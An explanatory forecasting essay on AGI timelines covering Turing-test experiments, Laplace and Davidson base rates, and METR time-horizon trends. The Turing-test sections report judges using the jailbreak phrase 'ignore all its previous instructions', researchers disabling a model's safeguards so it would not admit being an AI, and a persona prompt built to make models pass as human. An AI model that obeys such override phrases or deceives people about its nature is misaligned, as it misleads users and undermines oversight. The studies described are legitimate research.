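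The formula also shows a weakness of the 50% standard, which requires only that m and d are equal. In an extreme case, half the judges could be right every time and the other half wrong every time. The machine would pass on average, but it would lose every game if the organiser recruited only the good judges.

A small study can also easily miss a real difference between a machine and a person, so failing to find one does not show that they are indistinguishable. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 42% of its games with Prolific judges, but with 76 games this was not significantly below half. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to check that judges were not simply guessing, and judges recognised the person in 77% of the games against it. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't have this problem, because its win rate was significantly above half in both groups.

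According to Jones and Bergen, a machine can seem more human than a human because judges compare each candidate with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't fit their idea of an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These ideas may change quickly as people get used to chatbots, so the same model could do better or worse with judges in 2027.

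### What the persona prompt did

Both versions of the prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also included the human players' instructions, details of the interface and some recent news. The persona prompt added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

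The added description raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. He also said they won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing how much they knew.

Jones and Bergen respond to the possible objection that the researchers helped the model by prompting it. They argue that every AI system needs some kind of instruction, and that developers could train the behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Slang and typing errors might also seem like superficial tricks, but they argue that tricks alone can't produce a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than about half of the real people it is compared with.

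The last argument depends on how good the human foils are. No one had coached them, and Jones and Bergen admit that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. So the study shows that a well-prompted model can beat people with little preparation. A model would have to be considerably more convincing to get the same score against well-prepared foils.

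### What the judges asked

Judges used small talk in 61% of the games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked outright whether the candidate was human. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, which Turing's own examples of chess and arithmetic tested.

The most accurate judges used odd techniques, such as typing nonsense or telling the candidate to ignore all its previous instructions. The second is a common "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon the behaviour its developers or users have set. Few judges tried either technique, and it isn't clear whether the techniques worked or whether more skilful judges happened to choose them.

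Questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the machine. This counts against Mitch Kapor's expectation that a smart judge would expose a machine by asking what it is like to have a body and emotions. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate such answers because so many people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Kapor could fairly reply that a few messages leave no room for a clever follow-up question, and that these judges weren't the determined experts he had in mind.

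When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned the candidate's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were more often right when they focused on how directly a candidate handled questions, or when they picked as human the candidate who didn't know something any AI should know. To fool judges who look for ignorance, a model has to predict what an ordinary person would not know.

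Every system in the table did worse with the undergraduates than with the Prolific judges. Students at the same university could ask each other about campus life, such as where to have lunch, and Jones and Bergen think this may explain why they were better at spotting the AI. The rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet would allow less of this, because they don't let judges know the foils, but judges and foils who shared a profession or home town would still have some of the same advantage.

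### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is very short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a fifteen-minute limit. The 205 participants, recruited from Prolific, played 396 games, and judges couldn't stop early. The typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games, or 59%. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 67%. This is good evidence that judges could not reliably spot the model, but only weak evidence that it seemed *more* human than the foils. The p-value for that stronger claim was 0.023 before Jones and Bergen corrected for testing several hypotheses, and 0.05 afterwards.

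OpenAI's win rate with Prolific judges fell from 76% to 59% when questioning was ten minutes longer, but the model also changed, so the two effects can't be separated. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison because both took part in each version. LLaMa's win rate with Prolific judges fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance, but both are in the same direction.

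Other results on length are mixed. In the five-minute study, judges were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa but less accurate in longer games against ELIZA. In the fifteen-minute study, where every game was the same length, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than the others. Longer sessions probably help judges a little, but we can't tell how much from these experiments.

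### Reading conversations and asking the questions

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) report a much broader set of experiments in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. Their September 2025 manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The judges saw answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks. Three were language tasks (describing a picture, giving a word association and holding a conversation) and three were vision tasks (naming the main colour of an image, listing objects in it and moving one's gaze across it).

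In most of these tests, the judge looked at a single finished answer and decided whether a human or a machine had produced it. Zhang and colleagues summarised the results as

detectability = ½ [p(H|H) + p(M|M)]

where p(H|H) is the share of human answers that judges labelled human and p(M|M) is the share of machine answers that they labelled machine. A value of 1 means that judges were always right, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. For conversations, judges recognised 66% of the human side and 47% of the machine side, which gives a detectability of about 0.57. Picture descriptions also scored 0.57, and word associations 0.53.

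Judges who read a finished conversation can't ask questions, so Zhang and colleagues also built a live three-party test on a phone app. A judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for up to 20 exchanges. The judges told them apart every time, even when the human players tried to sound like machines.

The model sometimes answered a sensitive question by saying it was an AI program, and its replies differed in timing and length from those of people typing on a phone. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the live test with a version of Meta's LLaMA-3-70B whose safeguards they had disabled. Over 188 games, the 28 judges no longer had a perfect score, though they got better as the number of exchanges grew.

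ELIZA won 23% of its five-minute games in Jones and Bergen's study, while the far more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo won none in Zhang and colleagues' app. A win rate therefore depends partly on the instructions, the interface and the judges, and forecasters shouldn't treat it as a fixed property of a model.

Zhang and colleagues also used AI judges, most of them simple statistical classifiers. Given single sentences from conversations, a classifier correctly labelled 65% of the human-written ones and 67% of the machine-written ones. Human judges, who saw whole conversations, were about as good at identifying humans but much worse at identifying machines. Machine-written text evidently contained patterns that people overlooked. When the conversation classifiers judged systems they had not been trained on, they did slightly worse than people.

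The vision tasks matter less for most Turing-test questions, but they are relevant to Metaculus' "general AI" question, which allows participants to exchange images. Judges spotted machines somewhat more easily when the task was to list objects, correctly labelling 63% of machine answers and 53% of human ones. Still, GPT-4o was close to indistinguishable from people in all six tasks, with detectability between 0.44 and 0.56. No task involved a live conversation about a picture, in which a judge could ask why someone had noticed one thing and not another.

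### The distance to a two-hour test with experts

The three-party results come closest to the Turing test in Metaculus' "weakly general" question, which requires only reasonably well-informed judges and has no fixed length. They are much further from the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and Matthew Barnett's "long, informed, adversarial" test, which both require two hours. Barnett's test also requires experts on the human side. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as judges, to future work.

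A two-hour conversation at the pace of the fifteen-minute games would have about 176 messages instead of 22. With the same limit of 300 characters per message, it would total at most 53,000 characters, which a current model can easily take in at once, so the machine is unlikely to fail by forgetting its own story. The harder task is to keep inventing consistent details and to keep judging correctly what an ordinary person would and wouldn't know.

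More time helps a judge only if the judge interprets the evidence correctly. In an invented example, each question and answer gives the judge one independent clue, 55% of the clues point to the real person, and the judge goes with the majority, tossing a coin if there is a tie. The judge is then right about 63% of the time with 11 clues, from a fifteen-minute conversation of 22 messages, and about 83% of the time with 88 clues, from a two-hour conversation. But if only 45% of the clues point to the real person, because the judge has the wrong idea of how an AI writes, the judge is right about 37% of the time after fifteen minutes and 17% after two hours. Judges who picked GPT-5 over a real person 59% of the time might gain nothing from a longer conversation of the same kind.

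Real clues are not independent, and a long session offers new kinds of evidence, such as a contradiction between two stories told an hour apart. Still, the example suggests that forecasters have to consider the test's length and the judges' skill together. A long test could be easier for a machine than people expect if the judges are ordinary people, but much harder than anything in these experiments if they are experts.

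The two research groups seem to disagree about whether expertise helps judges. Jones and Bergen found that judges who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine answers but not human ones. Both findings could be true, because students and Prolific workers who call themselves knowledgeable may still know far less than a specialist. The second finding is more relevant to Barnett's test, but it probably understates what experts can do, since they judged finished answers and couldn't ask their own questions.

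Practice might also help judges, but when Zhang and colleagues told judges after each trial whether they had been right, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. An expert who spent weeks questioning the model before the test would get a different kind of practice, and could look for that model's particular habits.

Barnett's human foils would also be harder for a model to beat. The foils in Jones and Bergen's games were trying to seem human, but they had no prize to win and no special knowledge of how models fail. Barnett's expert foils could volunteer things that are hard for a model to fake, or respond to a strange message in a way that a trained judge would recognise.

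The successful persona, a shy 19-year-old who writes in slang and knows little about AI, would also be useless under Barnett's rules, because every human in the test would be an AI expert. The machine would have to play an expert with a career, colleagues and plausible gaps in knowledge. A current model could certainly discuss the technical side, but the short tests can't show whether it could do so for two hours like a particular tired or opinionated researcher.

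Barnett's pass mark is lower than an even split, which favours the machine. So does the age of the models in these studies. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, sixteen months before a forecaster would be writing about 2027.

Newer models may not be much better at imitating people, though. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a system's ability to do this and its scores on conventional measures of performance. GPT-4.5, among the strongest models of its time, did no better than a 1960s chatbot until someone described a character for it to play. A forecaster shouldn't assume that a model with higher scores in mathematics or programming will win more Turing tests, unless its developers have also worked on imitation.

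Until recently, AI systems lost to ordinary judges after five minutes, so they had very little chance against experts after two hours. That alone justified a very low forecast for any long test. The three-party results have removed that reason, but they don't justify a high forecast, because a machine can win short games with a persona and conversational style that might not work in a long one.

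## Starting from a base rate

A forecaster who had never heard of language models could still estimate the probability of AGI in 2027 from how long people have been trying to build it and how often comparable projects succeed. This estimate, called a base rate, is a starting point that the forecaster can then raise or lower using evidence about current systems.

The simplest base rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each calendar year from 1957 to 2026 counts as one attempt, the result is 0/70, or 0%. A forecast of 0% can't be right, because by the same reasoning nothing could ever happen for the first time.

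### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the opposite case, in which someone knows only that the sun has risen every day so far and wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, x, and assumed that every value of x between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start.

The same method works for an event that has failed to occur n times. If the true probability is x, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ, so high values of x become less believable as failures accumulate. Weighting each value of x by that chance, and scaling the weights so that they add up to 1, gives the density (n + 1)(1 − x)ⁿ. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of x under these weights:

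∫₀¹ x (n + 1)(1 − x)ⁿ dx = 1/(n + 2)

An easy way to remember the result is to imagine two extra trials before the real ones, one a success and one a failure. The total is then one success in n + 2 trials.

With 70 failures, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/72, or about 1.4%, for 2027. If AGI doesn't appear in 2027, the probability for 2028 is 1/73. After n failures, the probability of no success in the next k years is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). The probability that AGI appears in the ten years from 2027 to 2036 is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

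At the beginning of the record, when n = 0, the rule gives AGI an implausibly high 50% chance of arriving in 1957, the field's first full year, and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The result also depends on how long a trial is. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises to 99%, and if it is two years, the chance falls to 83%.

Counting in months rather than years now makes little difference, since 840 failed months give a 1.41% chance for 2027 and 70 failed years give 1.39%. Starting from an even chance still makes the estimate too high, because it treats AGI's absence so far as the only reason to doubt that it will arrive next year. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that knowledge should lower the estimate for every later year too.

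### A lower starting probability

Davidson (2021) proposed a fix in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has received only yearly figures on the resources going into AI research and the news that nobody has built AGI yet.

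His main change was to replace Laplace's even chance with a first-trial probability, p, which reflects how hard the project looked before anyone had tried. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

1/(1/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which p = 1/2. If p is 1/N, there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so a forecaster can choose p by asking how many years of work AGI seemed likely to need.

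| First-trial probability p | Even chance of AGI within | Probability for 1957 | Probability for 2027, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 50% | 1/72 = 1.39% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 2% | 1/120 = 0.83% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 1% | 1/170 = 0.59% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 0.33% | 1/370 = 0.27% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 0.1% | 1/1070 = 0.09% |

Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's figure from 50% to 1.4%, but they barely change the estimate when p is 1/1000, because someone who expected to wait a thousand years isn't surprised by 70 without success. Under this formula, the failures alone can't bring the probability below about 1.4%, which limits the common argument that AGI must be very unlikely next year because researchers have been failing for so long. A figure such as 0.1% comes almost entirely from the belief that AGI was going to take many centuries.

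Davidson's full formula has another setting, v, the number of imaginary successes before the record starts:

1/(1/p + n/v)

The smaller v is, the faster the probability falls as failures accumulate. If p is 1/100 and 50 years have passed without success, v = 0.1 lowers the probability to 1/600. He considered that too large a change, since 50 failures aren't very surprising when the chance of success is 1 in 100 each year. With v = 10 the probability drops only to 1/105, which he considered too small a change. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. When p is 1/300, moving v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability for 2027 only from 0.27% to 0.23%, so the rest of this section uses v = 1.

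### Four reference classes

Everything now depends on p. To choose it, Davidson used four reference classes, which are groups of comparable past cases.

He put the most trust in the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. Such fields have often succeeded within decades. Physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, for instance, but they had built an atom bomb by 1945. He listed 11 achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because he had picked successes, he adjusted downwards and took a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years as a cautious estimate, which gives a p of 1/300. An optimistic estimate, a 50% chance within 50 years, gives 1/50.

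He gave some weight to technologies that transformed work and society. He counted two such changes in the last 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, which would suggest odds of about 1 in 5,000 a year. But technology now advances much faster than it did in the Stone Age. If the chance of a transformation in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, the estimate for 1957 rises to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40. AGI is only one possible transformation, so its probability should be lower, and he set an upper limit of 1 in 130.

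The method can be checked against other technologies that scientists are now pursuing. A forecaster who gives every ambitious project a high p will predict more breakthroughs than actually occur. Davidson assumed that scientists are working towards ten transformative technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them will arrive in the next ten years. From this he derived an upper limit of 1/100 for p, although he put little trust in the exact number.

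Finally, AI Impacts studied how long notable mathematical conjectures remain open, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. This estimate uses the best data of the four but is the weakest analogy, because building AGI probably isn't much like proving a theorem.

| Reference class | Suggested p | Probability for 2027 | Davidson's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
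| Ambitious goal of a scientific field | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 0.27% to 0.83% | Most |
| Transformative technology | Below 1/130 | Below 0.50% | Some |
| Other technologies now in progress | Below 1/100 | Below 0.59% | Little |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 0.42% | Least |

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best estimate. As of the end of 2020, this gave a 4% probability of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range of about 1.5% to 9%.

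### Counting research effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit for counting trials, because the field did far more work in 2026 than in 1966. Davidson therefore also defined trials by growth in research effort and computing power. He used percentage growth because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of effort AGI requires, and because further progress in a field usually takes more and more work.

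According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, the number of researchers in a scientific field typically grows by about 4% a year. The report counts each 4% increase as one trial, so a typical field still has one trial a year. The report's preferred source suggested that AI research was growing by 11% a year, which gives 11/4 = 2.75 trials a year.

If that rate applies to the whole period, the 70 years contain about 192 failures. With p at 1/300, each new trial has about a 1/492 chance of success, or 0.20%. This is lower than the 0.27% for a calendar year because it counts more past failures. But 2027 contains 2.75 trials, which together give about 0.56%, about twice the calendar-year figure.

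Computing power has grown faster still. An OpenAI analysis suggested that a 1% increase in researchers was worth about a 5% increase in computing power, at least for classifying images. A trial is therefore a 20% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system so far.

Davidson counted 20% increases in computing power, starting from the amount that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing power had fallen by a factor of about 10¹¹, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. That run therefore used about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ times the starting amount, which is equivalent to 223 successive increases.

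Suppose, as a round number for the example, that the largest run has quadrupled every year since then and will do so again in 2027. It takes 7.6 increases of 20% to quadruple something, so the six years from 2021 to 2026 add about 46 failures, for a total of 269. The probability of at least one success in the next k trials is

k/(1/p + n + k − 1)

With p = 1/300, n = 269 and k = 7.6, this comes to about 1.3%, nearly five times the calendar-year figure. If computing power grew by only 20% in 2027, there would be only one trial, and the probability would be 0.18%. The probability therefore rises with growth in the coming year and falls with past growth, which adds failures.

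Relying on computing power alone has a weakness. If computing power stopped growing, 2027 would contain no trials and the calculated probability would be zero, even though thousands of researchers would still be at work.

Davidson also used biology to choose p. One version assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which a colleague estimated at about 10⁴¹ basic operations. It ignores failures before runs reached 10²¹ operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks. With the same yearly quadrupling, it gives a little over 2% for 2027. Davidson regarded the biological assumptions as highly speculative, but they show that a late start and a fast-growing input together can raise the base rate well above the calendar-year figure.

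His estimates for AGI by the end of 2036, made from the end of 2020, were as follows:

| Unit of trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Overall | 1% | 8% | 18% |

Spread evenly over the 16 years, the overall estimate of 8% is about 0.5% a year, and the range is about 0.06% to 1.2%.

To combine the methods, he gave each an initial weight and then reduced the weight of those that had assigned a higher probability to AGI by 2020. He also kept some weight for the possibility that AGI can't be built. The table below applies a simplified version of this procedure to 2027, using the three worked figures for p = 1/300.

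| Assumption | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 | Updated weight | Probability for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials are calendar years | 30% | 81% | 35.6% | 0.27% |
| Trials are growth in researchers | 30% | 61% | 26.7% | 0.56% |
| Trials are growth in computing power | 30% | 53% | 23.1% | 1.3% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 14.6% | 0% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives about 0.55%. A forecaster who knew nothing about current AI systems could reasonably start from about half a percent for 2027, or anywhere between 0.1% and 2% with different inputs.

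### Which projects are comparable?

The choice of reference class is the easiest part to criticize. Davidson's reviewers suggested several others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the long wait between the first idea of a flying machine and the Wright brothers. Comparing AGI with alchemy gives a much lower p than comparing it with the atom bomb.

He conceded that all his arguments for p were fairly weak and that someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction, but argued that several weak arguments from different classes can still narrow the range. The choice of p has a limited effect on a one-year forecast. Changing it from 1/300 to 1/100 or 1/900 moves the calendar-year figure to 0.59% or 0.10%. That difference matters a great deal to someone who needs to distinguish 0.1% from 0.6%, but AGI in 2027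 is unlikely at either figure.

A more basic objection is that p has no clear meaning. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method, describes it as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are repeated attempts with the same chance of success. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the guide replied that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method useless.

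A forecaster can judge how likely a field like this one was to succeed within 50 or 100 years, then work out which p matches that judgement. The commenter is right that nobody can say directly how likely AGI was in 1957, but this indirect estimate is still meaningful, though the judgement behind it may be poor.

Davidson also addressed the possible objection that the same method would give a sizable probability to finding the philosopher's stone. He answered that the inputs would be very different. Alchemists started much earlier, hardly anyone is working on the problem now, and most experts consider the goal impossible. For AGI, we already know that general intelligence can exist because humans have it.

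### When does the count begin?

The year 1956 is a natural starting point, but a forecaster could also start around 1945, when engineers built the first digital computers, or around 1650, when philosophers began trying to reduce reasoning to symbols. Someone could even argue that people have wanted to automate their work since 5000 BC.

With p at 1/300, starting in 1945 lowers the 2027 figure only from 0.27% to 0.26%, and starting in 1650 lowers it to 0.15%. Starting in 5000 BC would lower it to about 0.01% if every year counted equally, but a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a year does now. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, which puts the 2027 figure between 0.17% and 0.20%.

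Starting the count later leaves fewer failed years, which raises the probability, but never above p. If the count begins in 2000, roughly when a very large project could first afford computing power comparable to a brain's, the probability for 2027 is 0.31% with p at 1/300 and 0.79% with p at 1/100.

The figure rises much further if the forecaster also changes p. Someone who thinks large language models began a new era might start counting after 2020 and set p at 1/10. With six failures, the probability for 2027 is then 1/16, or about 6%. The reference classes don't support a p of 1/10, so it would have to come from an opinion about how promising language models are. The forecaster shouldn't then use that opinion again when adjusting for current progress.

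A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gave another argument for short waits. More and more people are interested in when AGI will arrive, so most of the people who ever ask will live close to its arrival. If their number grows exponentially, the typical one lives one doubling time before AGI. Anyone who argued this in 1970 would have been wrong, though the commenter could reply that few people were around to argue it then. The argument also assumes that a forecaster is a random draw from everyone who will ever ask, and that interest keeps growing until AGI arrives. Neither assumption is secure enough for the argument to change a one-year forecast much.

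### Are the trials alike?

Laplace and Davidson both assume that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. But research builds on earlier research, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson discussed this objection with two of his academic reviewers, Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser.

To test how much it matters, he built models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success within the first 100 years the same, so AGI was less likely in the early decades and more likely later in these models. For p = 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete the steps in order, and after about 50 years its yearly probability was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

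The agreement depends on not knowing how many achievements remain. If two independent ones are still missing and each has Laplace's 1/72 chance in 2027, the chance of getting both is 1/5184, or about 0.02%. Metaculus' "general AI" criteria, for example, require both passing a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car, and a forecaster who thinks neither is within reach should expect a long wait.

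Independence is a very strong assumption, though. A system good enough to fool expert judges for two hours might also be much better at following assembly instructions, in which case a breakthrough on one part would raise the chances of the other. The probability of achieving both missing parts is probably well above 0.02%, but below the probability of achieving either one alone.

### Does a base rate still matter?

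The most serious objection in 2026 is that the person in isolation has missed all the important news. Systems now match people on many tasks and pass short Turing tests, but a count of failed years leaves this out. A year in which researchers got much closer to AGI counts as one failure, the same as a year in which they made no progress.

Davidson said that his method ignores how close the field is to AGI and how fast it is moving. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. A forecaster in December 2026 has much less reason to lower the estimate this way and may want to raise it instead.

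He also accepted that a base rate can become useless. For example, once Apple has announced the next iPhone's release date, nobody needs to estimate it from past releases. The evidence about AGI is far less precise, so the base rate is still somewhat useful for judging how strong the other evidence has to be.

A probability of 0.55% means odds of about 1 to 181. To raise it to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 20 times as likely if AGI will arrive in 2027 as if it won't. A forecaster who starts from Laplace's 1.4% needs evidence that is only about 8 times as likely. A pass in a five-minute Turing test is weaker evidence than this, because we would expect one shortly before AGI but could just as easily see one ten years earlier.

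Davidson defines AGI as able to do virtually any cognitive task, while some of the Turing-test questions require only conversation. A lower standard justifies a higher p, but he admitted that his method is insensitive to small changes in the definition, because the same reference classes fit both versions. Forecasters therefore need evidence about the machines themselves to set different probabilities for a machine that can do any cognitive job and one that can pass for a person for two hours.

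## Adjusting for measured progress in AI

The base rate of about half a percent for 2027 ignores everything that AI systems can already do. A forecaster adds that evidence by multiplying the odds of AGI by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if AGI arrives in 2027) / P(evidence if it doesn't)

The measures below all show fast progress. They help with a one-year forecast only if they would look different were AGI still five years away.

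### METR's time horizons

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), writing for METR, proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours and the system's horizon is H, the probability of success is

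p = 1 / [1 + (t/H)^β]

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half. If β is 1, the same system succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress on the blog Planned Obsolescence, explains this as solving about half of the programming tasks that take five hours for a "low-context" human expert, meaning one who is new to the project. The system itself may finish such a task in minutes.

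Horizons grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

The last of these figures has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find where success drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a system solves nearly all of them, the estimated 50% point depends on a few lucky or unlucky attempts at the longest ones. METR therefore warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

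Longer tasks are expensive to add to benchmarks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

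The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

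In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are too artificial for us to learn much from them. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. A long Turing test differs from the tasks in the same ways, because the AI competes against people and can lose by giving one bad answer.

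METR's update supports part of this objection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside the laboratories show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. If we extrapolate the October figures slightly towards shorter tasks, the success rate reaches 50% at a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

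Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability. He estimates the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas benchmark trends would suggest horizons 33 and 41 times as long. An employee who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers. That would explain much of the gap but leave a factor of three or four.

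Naam also argues that progress on real tasks is much slower. He may be right at 80% reliability, but OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks were comparable, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months. They may not have been comparable, since employees could have changed the kinds of tasks they assigned.

### A worked extrapolation

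Suppose the horizon is H today, doubles every D months, and must reach a target length L. The wait in months is

D × log₂(L/H)

The central case assumes a 40-hour horizon on 3 September 2026 (when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra), a doubling time of 3.6 months, and a target of 2,000 hours (about a year of full-time work). L/H is then 50, which takes 5.64 doublings, or 20.3 months, so the horizon would reach the target in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

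| Case | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Target | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 2,000 hours | May 2028 |
| Start 2.3 times higher | 92 hours | 3.6 months | 2,000 hours | January 2028 |
| Start 2.3 times lower | 17 hours | 3.6 months | 2,000 hours | September 2028 |
| Slower growth | 40 hours | 7.6 months | 2,000 hours | March 2030 |
| A month's work | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 167 hours | April 2027 |
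| Three months' work | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 500 hours | October 2027 |
| Ten years' work | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 20,000 hours | May 2029 |
| OpenAI's real tasks, from October | 2.2 hours | 3.6 months | 2,000 hours | September 2029 |

Errors in the starting horizon move the date by only about four months, because a factor of 2.3 is little more than one doubling. The doubling time matters much more. The slower figure corresponds to a tripling each year, which was the pace before 2024 according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and can no longer grow so fast.

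The target time horizon is the least certain input. With the central starting point and doubling time, AI would reach any target below about 860 hours, or five months of work, before the end of 2027. Nobody knows whether a system with that horizon would match people at most cognitive tasks. A forecaster who defines AGI as a replacement for remote workers could defend a target anywhere from a month to several years, so the extrapolation alone can't determine whether AGI will arrive in 2027.

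The formula has no sensible target for a Turing test. Setting the target to two hours, the length of the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, gives a date of May 2025, but the time horizon measures tasks that take people effort, and seeming human takes a person almost none. A two-hour conversation is hard for a machine because expert judges are trying to expose it, and METR's tasks have no such opponent. Time horizons are therefore reasonable evidence about when AI will meet work-based definitions of AGI, but weak evidence about when it will fool a panel of experts.

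### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index can therefore keep tracking progress after individual tests become too easy. When Cotra made her forecasts for 2026, it covered 37 benchmarks and the top score was 154. In September 2026, Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167.

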